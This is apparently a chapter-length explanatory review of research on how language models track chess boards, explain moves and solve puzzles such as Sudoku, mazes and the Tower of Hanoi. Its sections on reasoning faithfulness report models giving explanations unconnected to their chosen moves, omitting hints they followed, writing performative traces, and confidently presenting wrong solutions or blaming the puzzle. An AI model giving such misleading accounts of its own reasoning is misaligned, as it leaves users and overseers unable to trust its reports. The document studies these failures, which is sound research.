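The backward search for e4 took three steps because the knight had moved twice. Tracing a piece that has moved fifteen times takes more steps, but a transformer has the same number of layers throughout the game. A six-layer model gives each token six rounds of processing, whether at move 5 or move 500.

Merrill and colleagues proved this intuition formally, using chess moves written as start and end squares as one of their examples. A fixed-depth transformer with limited numerical precision can compute only functions in the class TC⁰, which are those computable by constant-depth circuits with gates that count their active inputs. Tracking five objects through an arbitrary series of rearrangements is as hard as any problem in NC¹, a class whose circuits may get deeper as the input gets longer. A sequence of chess moves can encode any such series.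 If NC¹ is larger than TC⁰, as is generally assumed, no such transformer can track the board correctly in one pass for move lists of every length.

The theorem doesn't fix the move at which a given network starts to fail, and real games are short. Walker and Lyons measured this. They trained networks on ten million human games from Lichess to output the full position after every move, including castling rights and move counters. An answer counted only if all 75 parts of the position were right. The test games were either human games or games of random legal moves, some of which the researchers cut to the lengths of the human games. These are the shares of positions that their transformers got exactly right:

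| Layers | Human games | Random games, same lengths | Random games, full length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.7% | 12.4% | 2.6% |
| 2 | 74.4% | 39.1% | 8.6% |
| 4 | 99.9% | 92.5% | 59.5% |
| 6 | 99.96% | 97.4% | 72.9% |

Six layers are enough to follow an ordinary game almost perfectly. This isn't just recall, because the score was still 99.95% after excluding the roughly 17% of move sequences in the human test games that also occurred in training. Large language models have many more than six layers, so the theorem can't explain why one loses track of a knight at move 12.

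The random games show a different weakness, because every individual move in them also occurs in the training games and only the positions are unfamiliar. The drop from 99.96% to 97.4% means that the network followed 77% of these games without an error, compared with 99.6% of the human games. Unfamiliar positions may also explain why illegal moves came late in Game Arena's error-prone games, even though the models were given the FEN line on every turn and didn't have to remember the position.

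Long games also make the board harder to track. Full-length random games last 328 half-moves on average, compared with 69 for the human games. The six-layer transformer got 90% of positions exactly right between half-moves 80 and 100, 38% between 320 and 340, and almost none after 400. Even then, 96% of the individual parts of a position were correct, or all but about three of 75. Some of the errors were in the move counters, which rarely get so high in human games.

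Recurrent networks keep a running summary and update it with each move. With two layers, the three recurrent designs that Walker and Lyons tested got 97% to 99% of positions right in human games, compared with 74% for the transformer. The gap nearly disappeared in larger networks, except on random games.

All these networks were trained to predict the correct board after every move, whereas a language model is trained only to predict the next token. The experiment therefore shows what a transformer can learn about chess, but a chatbot may have learned much less.

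### Writing the position down

A model can work around the limit on depth by writing out the position after each move. On the next pass, it can read that position and apply a single move to it, which takes the same small amount of work however long the game has lasted.

A model that rewrites the board after each move has to copy every unchanged square correctly, which is 62 of the 64 for a normal move, and any error carries over into every later position. If each rewrite is 99.9% reliable, the chance that the position is still right after 80 half-moves is $0.999^{80}$, or about 92%. At 99% reliability, it would be about 45%.

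Harnesses can remove the need to track the board from the moves. The site chessbenchllm, which publishes the Lichess-based leaderboard from the previous section, gives the model a FEN line, a text drawing of the board and the list of moves on every turn. The best models on that leaderboard almost always make legal moves, which is evidence that they can read a position but little evidence that they could follow a game from the moves alone.

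### Reading, rules and judgement in ChessQA

Wen and colleagues designed ChessQA to separate these abilities. Its 3,500 questions fall into five categories, roughly in the order in which people learn chess:

| Category | Questions | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | 1,100 | List the pieces, find legal moves, give the FEN line after up to 15 half-moves |
| Motifs | 600 | Spot patterns such as pins and forks |
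| Short Tactics | 900 | Find the best move in a puzzle |
| Position Judgment | 500 | Pick the engine's evaluation from five options |
| Semantic | 400 | Pick the human comment that fits a move, from four options |

In October 2025, GPT-5 with reasoning switched on had the highest overall score of the 15 models, at 79.3%. It scored 97% on Structural questions and 40% on Position Judgment, where guessing would give 20%. If the overall score is the share of all questions answered correctly, GPT-5 averaged about 79% on the other three categories. It could nearly always read the board and apply the rules, but it was much worse at judging which side stood better.

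Other models broke down much earlier. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 43% overall and Llama 4 Scout 9%. The average on Short Tactics was 17.4%, the lowest of any category. (Part of that is the format, since a model can't easily guess one move out of thirty or so.)

Longer reasoning improved scores. GPT-5 scored 44.0% with reasoning off and 79.3% with it on, while its answers grew from about 1,200 tokens to 9,100. Models that ran in both modes gained an average of 14.7 points. This would fit with models rebuilding the board in writing, though longer answers also leave more room to compare moves.

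To measure how much misreading the board lowers models' scores, Wen and colleagues added a list of every piece and its square to the prompts. Claude 3.5 Haiku rose from 14.5% to 23.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 24.1% to 31.0%. However, 100 of the questions ask for this list. If those stayed in the test, they could account for up to 2.9 points of each gain. Most of the improvement would still come from questions that require knowing where the pieces are but don't ask for the list.

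Newer models have taken the puzzle part of the test under easier conditions. Tang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation*, used 900 puzzles chosen in the same way, and supplied both the piece list and every legal move. Their results for general-purpose models included these:

| Model | Beginner | Intermediate | Advanced | Expert | All 900 puzzles |
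|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95% | 84% | 54% | 31% | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 86% | 70% | 44% | 75.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 65% | 59% | 34% | 19% | 40.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32% | 29% | 15% | 11% | 25.6% |

Because of the extra help, these scores aren't comparable with the 2025 ones, but they do show that correct information about the current board is not enough to solve puzzles reliably. Gemini 3 Pro failed more than half of the expert puzzles even when given lists of every piece and every legal move. Poor judgement could explain this, but the model could also be losing track of the pieces. The lists describe only the current position, so once the model imagines a first move, it has to track the pieces itself, and longer variations give it more chances to make a mistake.

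### No adequate board, or a board that models use badly?

Small and older models seem to lose track of the board because they don't represent it adequately in the first place. Fauber (2024), in *Learning the Latent Rules of a Game from Data*, gave ten general models of up to eight billion parameters 1,000 positions with the pieces listed square by square. None produced a legal move. Some had not been trained to follow instructions and may not have understood the task, but instruction-tuned versions of Llama and Mistral also failed.

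Among models that don't reason, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct has kept a lasting lead at chess, which suggests that general ability isn't enough to keep track of the board, at least without written steps. It probably leads because it saw many more game records in training and learned to follow the games, much as Karvonen's small network did.

GPT-5's mistakes are harder to explain in this way, because it scores 97% on the Structural questions and can clearly produce an accurate board when the question calls for one. Its published mistakes suggest that the board goes wrong during the reasoning. In one expert puzzle, GPT-5 listed the pieces correctly, apart from an oddly written square for Black's king. It then rejected the right move, a knight from d7 to f6, on the grounds that White's queen on h4 could later capture on d8. The knight on f6 would block the queen's path to d8, so GPT-5 had lost track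 of the position after a single imagined move.

Models still misread the board, and Wen and colleagues may undercount these errors. They sort GPT-5's errors into four types, one of which is sound analysis followed by a wrong final move. In their example of that type, GPT-5 captures a queen with a rook on c4. But in the FEN line, Black's only rook is on b4. The piece on c4 is a pawn, which can't capture straight ahead, so GPT-5's analysis was already based on a misread board.

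For the strongest models, then, the second reading is closer to the truth, because they can produce a good board but don't use it reliably. A model with a steady internal board should also give the same evaluation when someone rotates or mirrors the position, and a test described on Lichess uses this idea. Probes could settle the matter more directly, but they need access to a model's internal numbers. Outside researchers don't have that access for GPT-5, so they have to infer its board from what it writes.

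## Does a fluent explanation mean correct reasoning?

When a model explains a chess move, it can be right or wrong about the move, and its stated reasons can be true or false. Researchers call the reasoning faithful if those reasons are what led the model to the move, whether or not they are true. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) points out that faithful reasoning can therefore still be wrong.

In the earlier back-rank position, White's rook is on e1 and Black's king is on g8 behind its own three pawns. A model might misread the FEN line and write that Black's h-pawn is on h6, so the king could escape to h7 and rook to e8 would not be mate. If it plays king to f2 instead, the move is weak and the stated reason is false, but the reasoning is faithful because the model did reject the mate due to the misplaced pawn.

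Suppose another model has seen this pattern so often in training that it picks rook to e8 immediately, and only then writes the textbook explanation. Every sentence of the explanation is true, but the model didn't use any of it to choose the move. A model that did work out the mate step by step could write exactly the same text, so readers can't tell from the text alone whether it faithfully describes how the model chose the move.

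Parfenova (2026), in *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?*, describes a model that gave a false reason for a correct move. The position is an endgame study in which White's best result is a draw. The model chose pawn to h4, which would get full marks against an answer key, but explained that Black's king was too far away to stop the pawn and that White was now winning. A person thinking aloud about the same puzzle had noticed that Black's pawn also looked unstoppable.

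### Checking an explanation claim by claim

Hebbar and colleagues measured how often the reasons models state for chess moves are true. In their method, ACT-Eval (August 2026), they give a model a position as a FEN line, along with a move, and ask it to explain the move to a club-level player.

GPT-5.4 then splits the comment into atomic claims, each a single statement about the position, and splits each claim into sub-claims. A claim must include the moves that lead up to it, because nobody can check "after knight to h5, White can capture on g6" without them. GPT-5.4 also acts as the judge and must use chess tools before deciding. The tools can show what is on a square, list the squares a piece attacks, play out a sequence of moves or ask Stockfish for an evaluation. A claim counts as correct only if all its sub-claims are. In the earlier comment about the queen move to e4, two of the three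 sub-claims are false, so the comment counts as one false claim.

The test has 325 position-move pairs. Of these, 75 come from Irving Chernev's textbook *Logical Chess* and 50 from an annotated study of the 2026 Candidates tournaments. The other 200 use 100 positions in which strong club players are likely to go wrong, each paired once with the engine's best move and once with the likely human error. For the 125 positions with expert commentary, the researchers also counted how many of the expert's points each model mentioned.

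| Model | False sub-claims, no tools | False sub-claims, with tools | Expert points covered, no tools | Expert points covered, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.0% | 6.7% | 58.2% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.8% | 13.4% | 45.3% | 58.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0% | 9.2% | 44.6% | 44.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.7% | 14.6% | 30.1% | 53.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 44.1% | Not tested | 16.0% | Not tested |
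| Qwen3-8B | 55.5% | Not tested | 13.9% | Not tested |

In the "with tools" condition, the model writing the comment could use the same kind of tools as the judge. Tools reduced false sub-claims for all four models tested with them, but the improvement looks smaller for whole claims. GPT-5.4's rate of false sub-claims fell by more than half, but its share of fully correct claims rose only from 53.9% to 59.4%, possibly because comments written with tools contain more checkable details per claim, and a single false detail makes the whole claim false.

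The two Qwen models ran with reasoning switched off, so their figures may understate what they can do. With reasoning on, they often used up their 2,048 tokens before writing any comment. Qwen3-8B did this in 46 of 50 trial positions. In one attempt, Qwen3-32B tried to decode the row `r2q1rk1`, left out the last empty square and counted seven squares instead of eight. It kept going over the same row and never reached the move it was supposed to explain.

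The models also made different kinds of errors. The open-weight models mostly put pieces on the wrong squares or proposed illegal moves. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 largely avoided these mistakes in the current position but lost track of the pieces several moves into a variation, much as GPT-5 did in its chess puzzles. With tools, the remaining errors were mostly tactical, such as describing an idea as working when the opponent had a defence, or a reply as forced when it wasn't.

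A comment can also pass the fact check but miss why a move is strong. In one test position, Black gives check with the queen on h4, and king to g1 is the only reply that avoids immediate mate. Black's rook on g5 then captures a bishop on g2, again with check. This opens the diagonal from h4 to White's undefended queen on e7, and Black wins the queen because White has to answer the check. One comment called the first check the strongest move and described a mating attack, but never mentioned the rook capture.

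Hebbar and colleagues describe the individual claims in that comment as factually defensible, but that description is too generous. The comment lists queen to h2 as one of Black's threats after king to g1, but no black piece protects h2, so White's king would take the queen. The judge is instructed to accept a threat if the move is legal, even if it gains nothing. ACT-Eval's error rates therefore leave out some claims that a chess teacher would correct.

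### Recognising a bad move

An explanation should also make clear whether the move was any good. Hebbar and colleagues compared each comment's verdict with Stockfish's on 265 moves, of which 41 were mistakes or blunders. A comment that never criticises anything would agree with Stockfish on 84.5% of these moves, so they used the F1 score, which combines the share of criticised moves that really were bad with the share of bad moves that the model caught:

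$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{bad moves caught}}{\text{moves criticised} + \text{bad moves in the test}}$$

Without tools, GPT-5.4 criticised 39 moves, and only 5 of them were bad. That gives 10/80, or 12.5%. Picking 39 moves at random would catch about 6 bad ones, so GPT-5.4's criticism was no better than chance. Criticising every single move would score 26.8%, more than any of the four leading models managed without tools. Qwen3-32B did best, at 40.9%, by criticising 91 moves and catching 27 of the bad ones, even though 44% of its sub-claims were false. (The bad moves seem to come almost entirely from the positions in which people tend to go wrong, so they probably look natural.)

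With tools, GPT-5.4 caught all 41 bad moves and wrongly criticised only 2 others, for an F1 of 97.6%. Stockfish was one of its tools and also supplied the answer key, so the score mainly shows that GPT-5.4 can report an engine's evaluation accurately, not that it can judge moves itself. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached only 64.7% with tools because it often used up its ten rounds of tool calls without writing a comment. All 19 bad moves it missed were in positions where it wrote nothing. The missing comments also lowered its coverage of expert points, which was 60.3% in the positions where it did write one.

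### How far the judge can be trusted

ACT-Eval still depends on a language model to choose the tools and interpret the results. Four players rated between 1800 and 2200 on Lichess tested this judge by checking 50 claims without seeing its rulings. They agreed with 83% to 94% of its rulings that a claim was false, but with only 14% to 57% of its rulings that a claim was correct. The second range is rough because the judge accepted only 15 of the 50 claims and the researchers counted a player's answer of "mostly correct" as incorrect. Even so, the judge clearly accepts many false claims.

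The tools help the judge catch false claims. Of 29 claims that all four players confidently marked as false, it missed 21% with tools and 48% without them.

The judge also sometimes rejects valid claims. One comment claimed that White "cannot prevent" a black knight from reaching b4. The judge found that the knight move stayed legal after several white replies, which supports the claim, but still called it false. Hebbar and colleagues therefore warn against treating the error rates as a minimum.

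Gemini 3.1 Pro also judged the comments that three models had written with tools. It ranked the models in the same order as GPT-5.4 did, with Gemini best, then GPT-5.4, then DeepSeek. But GPT-5.4 judged 7.5% of Gemini's sub-claims false, while Gemini judged only 3.2% of its own false, so the ranking is more reliable than the exact percentages.

### Why an ordinary judge misses false claims

Asking a language model to score a whole explanation takes much less work. *Bridging the Gap between Expert and Language Models* (2024) introduced GCC-Eval, a method of this kind for chess. The model is given a human comment and some engine analysis, and it scores the explanation from 1 to 5 on qualities such as relevance and completeness.

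Hebbar and colleagues ran GCC-Eval on 1,948 comments and compared the scores with their own results. In 451 of the comments, at least half of the checkable sub-claims were false. GCC-Eval still gave about a third of those a relevance score of 4 or more. The comparison within each model is more revealing:

| Model, without tools | All comments rated 4 or more for relevance | Mostly false comments rated 4 or more |
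|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 96.9% | 96.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 93.2% | 92.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.4% | 8.0% |

GCC-Eval distinguished GPT-5.4's comments from Qwen3-8B's, but not GPT-5.4's mostly false comments from its other comments. Hebbar and colleagues attribute the difference between models largely to fluency. A judge that understands the board poorly can't recognize that a queen on e4 doesn't attack b4, and an engine score for the whole position doesn't show it either.

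GCC-Eval's relevance score is meant to reward comments for sticking to the move, which a comment can do even if it describes the wrong threat. A high overall score can therefore mislead people who read it as a sign of correctness. One comment in the study scored 4.9 out of 5 although two of its three factual claims were false. Fluency is an even weaker sign of chess skill. Bhaskar and colleagues tested a small chess model that lost all 32 of its games, although a language-model judge rated its explanations 4.94 out of 5 for fluency.

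### Guessing the move from its explanation

Chess tools can test whether a stated reason is true, but not whether it influenced the model. Parfenova's indirect approach assumes that if an explanation contains the real reasons for a move, a reader should be able to identify the move even when it is blanked out.

GPT-4.1-mini wrote explanations for 200 endgame puzzles from Lichess. With the move notation removed from the explanations, it recovered its original move 38% to 40% of the time, depending on the style of explanation, though it could have been choosing the same move again from the position alone. It recovered the correct move only 6% to 9% of the time, mostly because it was weak at these puzzles. It solved about 8% of them, and only half of its moves were legal.

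To separate these possibilities, Parfenova gave 50 of the puzzles to two other models and varied what they saw. The table gives the share of cases in which they found the move that GPT-4.1-mini had chosen:

| Information given | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Position only | 4.7% | 0.7% |
| Position and explanation, moves removed | 7.3% | 2.0% |
| Position and an explanation from another puzzle | 0.7% | 1.3% |
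| Position and full explanation | 68.0% | 73.7% |

The full explanation usually reveals the move by naming it. When the moves are masked, the rest of the text barely helps, and the small gains over the position alone could be chance. The two models also returned no usable move in more than half of the cases with a masked explanation, and these counted as misses.

This is only weak evidence that the explanations are unfaithful, because the real reasons for a chess move often consist of other moves. One participant in the study rejected a king move to d6 after calculating that both sides would then push their pawns and make a queen. That was surely a genuine reason, but removing the moves would leave almost nothing of it. The test is better evidence that the general remarks around the moves, such as a claim that the king becomes more active, do little to single out one move.

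Parfenova also found that chess vocabulary is a poor sign of correctness. In rook endings, GPT-4.1-mini's chosen move was easier to recover from explanations that used the expected terms than from those that didn't (52% against 40%), but it was correct less often (9% against 14%). In pawn endings, recovery was much higher with the expected terms (55% against 26%), but correctness was only slightly higher (14% against 11%). Some of these groups are small, so the differences in correctness may be due to chance.

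Another experiment used Qwen2.5-32B to compute a probability for every legal move. Given only the position, Qwen ranked the correct move in its top three in 42% of puzzles with one style of prompt and 40% with another. When Parfenova added an explanation from a different puzzle, these figures fell to 26% and 22%. Adding the full explanation for the same puzzle made GPT-4.1-mini's chosen move much more likely, but didn't make the correct move more likely.

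So irrelevant explanations can affect a model's choices. A reasoning model reads its own trace as it goes, so a plausible false sentence near the start might mislead it later in the same way. The experiment doesn't test this directly, since Qwen was reading text another model had written.

### Better moves with worse reasons

*How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, from April 2026, shows how training can disconnect a model's stated reasons from its moves. The researchers fine-tuned copies of Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, on different chess data. The "Best Move" data trains the model to answer a position immediately with the engine's choice, without reasoning. The "Best Line" data trains it to give the next four to six half-moves of best play, followed by the change in the engine's evaluation. Both large training mixes also included smaller amounts of other material. The researchers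 then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers on several chess tasks, and in this stage the model wrote out its reasoning before answering.

Another language model, gpt-oss-120b, scored the traces out of 10. The score averages three qualities, including whether the final answer follows from the trace. The researchers deliberately left factual accuracy out of this score and measured it separately, as the share of moves mentioned in the trace that were legal.

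| After reinforcement learning | Best Move data | Best Line data | Best Move, then Best Line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal move when choosing freely | 98% | 93% | 98% |
| Found the best of five moves | 60% | 57% | 62% |
| Moves in the trace that were legal | 83% | 88% | 90% |
| Reasoning quality (score before) | 2.2 (5.0) | 5.1 (4.9) | 4.8 (5.1) |

The Best Move model played well, but its traces did not match its answers. In one example, the trace includes a possible king move to f2 and then a discussion of making the rooks more active, but the model's answer is b2b3, a pawn move that does not appear in the trace. The judge gave this trace 1 out of 10 for faithfulness.

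At the same time, the share of legal moves in the Best Move model's traces rose from 48% to 83%. Its stated reasons became more accurate but less and less related to its moves. A check for hallucinated moves would have shown only the gain in accuracy.

The Best Line model is the main counterexample, because its moves were nearly as good and its traces stayed connected to them. The model trained on both kinds of data did best on most measures and had a similar quality score, but it also had twice as much fine-tuning data. The researchers suggest that whole lines of play teach a model how positions change and what they are worth, which it can then use in its reasoning. Training on single moves may instead teach a model to pick strong moves without being able to explain them, so it writes a justification for a move it has in effect already chosen. That explanation is plausible, but the experiments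 covered only one base model. The faithfulness scores also came from a language model, and they correlated moderately with those of two of the researchers (0.68 and 0.43).

Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, found a similar split without using a language model as a judge. They taught two 8-billion-parameter models to write traces in a fixed format that lists candidate moves and estimates each one's chance of winning. A program could then check whether the model's final move was the one with the highest estimate in its trace.

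After this first stage, a model based on Llama found the best move 21.5% of the time, and its moves agreed with its traces 97.8% of the time. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only the move raised its accuracy to 54.1%, but agreement fell to 31.2%, so in more than two thirds of positions the model played a move that it had ranked below another in its own analysis. For a model based on Qwen3, agreement fell less, from 96.1% to 72.1%.

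The researchers then also rewarded correct statements in the trace, such as whether a move was a capture and how likely it was to win. Accuracy stayed about the same, at 54.5% for the Llama-based model and 53.6% for the Qwen-based one, while agreement rose to 98.5% and 97.8%. The trade-off can therefore be avoided. A similar trade-off appeared in mathematics, where models can also reach right answers without a valid proof. When Kim, Wang and colleagues rewarded a small model only for final answers to school word problems, its accuracy rose from 44.6% to 76.0%, but the share of answers that matched the trace's conclusion fell from 82.1% to 62.1%.

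If a trace rates one move highest and the model plays another, the stated comparison can't be what decided the move. A match is weaker evidence that the comparison did decide it, because a model that chose its move first and then wrote percentages to support it would pass the check every time.

A long trace doesn't mean careful reasoning either. In another of the researchers' experiments, which rewarded only the final move, traces of 256 to 512 tokens led to the right move 86% of the time, compared with 27% for traces longer than 1,024 tokens. The researchers interpreted the long traces as a sign of confusion, though harder positions probably also led to longer traces.

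### When the written steps do real work

Some reasoning traces clearly affect the answer. GPT-5's large gain on ChessQA with reasoning switched on would be hard to explain if it only wrote justifications for moves it had already chosen. A transformer can also compute only a limited amount in one pass, so longer calculations have to go through the text. However, the text may not be a plain account of the reasoning. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites Levy and colleagues, who argue that a trace may be better understood as intermediate work stored for the model's own use than as a message to a reader.

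The most direct way to test whether a trace affects a model's answer is to change the trace. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes experiments by Lanham and colleagues, who cut traces short, inserted mistakes or reworded them, and checked whether the answer changed. In the back-rank position, a researcher could insert the false statement that the king can escape to h7. If the model still plays rook to e8, it probably wasn't relying on that part of the trace, or it noticed the mistake. If it switches to a king move, the trace influenced its choice.

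Results from such experiments vary with the model and the task. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), which also inserts errors into traces, links a trace's influence to the task's difficulty. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites two earlier studies in which a model's reasoning tended to be faithful when the model needed that reasoning to do well.

Other experiments put a hint in the prompt, such as a suggested answer, and check whether a model that follows the hint mentions it. Reasoning models do better than other models on these tests, but *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* cites a study in which they mentioned the hint less than 20% of the time. That figure doesn't apply directly to chess puzzles, which usually contain no hint.

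Even a useful reasoning trace can mislead readers about when the model settled on its answer. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) examined nine open models on seven reasoning benchmarks and estimated from their internal numbers when each had settled on an answer. The models had often done so before their written reasoning reached that answer, but they kept writing as if they were still undecided. A strong model might do this with a back-rank mate that it can find without writing anything. It is less likely to do so with a long combination that it can solve only by writing out the moves, so the trace is a better guide to its reasoning there.

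## Do the same failures appear in other puzzles?

In other puzzles, language models make many of the same errors as in chess. They lose track of a position, break a rule, or present a wrong solution as correct. The best models of late 2026 do far better than those of early 2025 and have helped solve famous open problems in mathematics, but they still fail about a third of very hard Sudokus and three quarters of large mazes.

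### Logic grids and Sudoku

In a logic grid, the solver uses clues to work out who lives in each of several houses, what they drink and so on. *ZebraLogic* (Lin, Le Bras and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three houses. According to two of its six clues, the milk drinker isn't in the second house, and the person who loves cooking lives directly to the left of the milk drinker. The milk drinker must have a neighbour on the left, which rules out the first house, so the milk drinker lives in the third house and the person who loves cooking lives in the second. The other clues settle the rest in the same way.

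With N houses and M attributes, there are $(N!)^M$ possible arrangements. That makes 216 for the example, and about $1.4 \times 10^{17}$ for six houses with six attributes. The researchers generated 1,000 puzzles, 40 in each of 25 sizes, and counted an answer only if the whole grid was right:

| Model | All puzzles | Under 10³ arrangements | 10³ to 10⁶ | 10⁶ to 10¹⁰ | Over 10¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
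| o1 | 81.0% | 97.2% | 92.1% | 78.0% | 42.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.7% | 98.4% | 95.7% | 73.5% | 28.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36.2% | 84.7% | 28.9% | 4.0% | 1.0% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 80.0% | 19.6% | 2.5% | 0.5% |

The two reasoning models, o1 and DeepSeek-R1, could handle much larger grids than the others, but their accuracy also fell as the grids grew. (The researchers ran o1 three times and took the best result, so its small overall lead over DeepSeek-R1 may not mean much.)

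*Sudoku-Bench* (Seely, Imajuku and colleagues, 2025) collects 100 puzzles that a solver can't solve by following a memorised routine. Twenty are hard ordinary Sudokus. The others add rules, such as requiring the digits along an arrow to add up to the digit in its circle. Many begin with few digits or none, so the solver must first work out how the rules interact. The best model, o3-mini, solved 11 of the 15 smallest grids (4×4) but only 2 of the 70 full-size ones.

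Models most often failed by confidently presenting a wrong solution. Some instead claimed that the puzzle lacked information or contradicted itself. Sakana AI (2025), which made the benchmark, describes models that place digits in a series of plausible steps, reach a contradiction near the end and then tell the user the puzzle is wrong. According to The Aggregate Digest, the top score on full-size grids was still only 25.7% by March 2026, achieved by GPT-5.

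Ordinary Sudoku can be very hard too. Davis, Haller and colleagues (2026), in *Lattice Deduction Transformers*, used 9×9 puzzles that require long chains of deduction. In April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4-Pro solved none of 200. In October the researchers gave newer models 50 of these puzzles, along with 50 Snowflake Sudokus (a variant on a snowflake-shaped board, with digits from 1 to 6) and 50 mazes of 30 by 30 cells, in which the model had to mark a shortest path:

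| Model | Hard Sudoku | Snowflake Sudoku | Maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 68% | 100% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% | 100% | 26% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 96% | 12% |

The two rounds used different models and samples, but a rise from zero to these levels can't be noise. Many of the remaining Sudoku failures were also not wrong answers. Claude Opus 5.5 reached its 100,000-token output limit on 14 of the 23 puzzles it failed, and provider errors accounted for 6 of GPT-6 Astra's 16 failures. But GPT-6.1 Sol returned 12 grids that broke a row, column or box rule, the Sudoku equivalent of an illegal move.

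As in chess, a small specialised program does much better. Davis and colleagues trained an 800,000-parameter network that solved 99.999% of 422,786 puzzles of the same kind. When it couldn't find a solution, it usually returned no answer rather than a wrong one.

### Tower of Hanoi and the river crossing

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Apple researchers Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) used four puzzles that they could make longer without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With $n$ disks this takes at least $2^n-1$ moves, or 7 for three disks and 1,023 for ten. In the river crossing, pairs of actors and agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is present. The other two involve swapping rows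 of checkers and rearranging stacks of blocks.

Shojaee and colleagues compared reasoning models with ordinary versions of the same models, collecting 25 answers at each puzzle size and checking every move with a simulator. On the easiest puzzles, the ordinary models did as well or better and wrote less. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles. On the largest, every model's accuracy fell to zero. Near that point the reasoning models also began to write less, although they were far below their limit of 64,000 tokens. Giving them an explicit algorithm didn't help. The researchers concluded that the models had failed to develop general problem-solving abilities.

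Critics replied within days. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, pointed out that the river crossing has no solution for six or more pairs with a boat that holds three. The test included such cases and scored every answer to them as a failure, even if a model correctly answered that the puzzle was impossible. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) also criticises the test for including unsolvable configurations. This criticism invalidates the results for the unsolvable crossings, but it doesn't affect the smaller crossings or the other three puzzles.

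Lawsen also argued that the models didn't have enough room for their answers. At about 10 tokens per move, 64,000 tokens are enough for 12 disks but not for 13. However, most models failed before reaching nine disks, and a solution for eight takes only 255 moves, or about 2,600 tokens. Lawsen acknowledged this and suggested that the models stopped before they ran out of room. As evidence, he cited a replication in which a model stopped listing moves and wrote that it was doing so to avoid a long answer.

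Lawsen asked several models for a short program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. Nearly all of the programs were correct, though he ran few trials. This is good evidence that the models know the method, but it is a standard programming exercise, and writing it down is much easier than carrying it out for hundreds of moves. Similarly, a model can explain how every chess piece moves and still lose track of where a piece is during a game.

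A sudden collapse doesn't require a sudden loss of ability. If a model gets 99% of its moves right and never corrects an error, it solves five disks (31 moves) about 73% of the time and eight disks only 8% of the time:

$$0.99^{31} \approx 0.73 \qquad 0.99^{255} \approx 0.08$$

Lawsen objects to such calculations because models can recognise their limits and adapt to them. The calculation also doesn't explain why the models wrote less on the hardest puzzles. But it fits the overall pattern better than a general inability to reason does. The 2025 models probably knew how to solve the Tower of Hanoi but couldn't carry out a long procedure in text without making a mistake or stopping early.

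Current models still have some trouble with long, exact output. In the October 2026 maze test, each model returned 16 to 18 malformed grids out of 50. Almost all had a row of 29 characters instead of 30, although copying a row doesn't require understanding the maze.

### Mathematical proof

Mathematics tests that check only final answers can overstate a model's ability. In *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues gave reasoning models the six problems of the 2025 US mathematical olympiad and had human experts grade the full proofs. Most models scored less than 5%, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored about 25%. The models usually presented their flawed proofs as complete solutions. A false step in such a proof closely resembles the invented bishop in the back-rank example.

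This result was soon out of date. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 out of 42 points at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. By 2026 models were proving new results. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of the model, describes its work on the gaps between prime numbers. For more than a decade, the best known result was that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart. Julia Stadlmann recently lowered this bound to 240, and GPT-6 Astra helped lower it to 186. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude and that a computer can check line by line.

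GPT-6 Astra also scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level problems. The benchmark checks only final answers, so the score doesn't show how many of the arguments were sound. The new theorems are better evidence of sound reasoning, but they are selected successes, so they don't give a failure rate.

### Questions that people find easy

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer quickly. One asks how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 groups, each with an original and three close variants. At least three out of four people had solved each original. Every question had fooled at least one model during development, so the test is deliberately aimed at weak spots.

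The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The researchers also calculated how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it tried each of the four questions in a group four times. By this stricter measure, the same five models averaged 86%. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, at 92.4%.

If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were spread evenly across questions, its single-try accuracy of 97.8% would give a score of only $0.978^{16}$, or about 70%. The actual score is higher because the model's errors are concentrated on a few questions. The leading models rarely failed a whole group. In most groups where one of them made an error, it answered three of the four questions correctly every time. They generally had the ability that a group tested but didn't apply it to every version of the question.

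Visual perception errors made up 73% of the wrong answers. The most common were misjudged positions or directions and miscounted objects. Many errors would involve images simply because 58% of the questions include them, but the models were also less reliable on those questions. The nine best models were consistently right on 64% to 89% of the groups with images, compared with 83% to 97% of the text-only groups.

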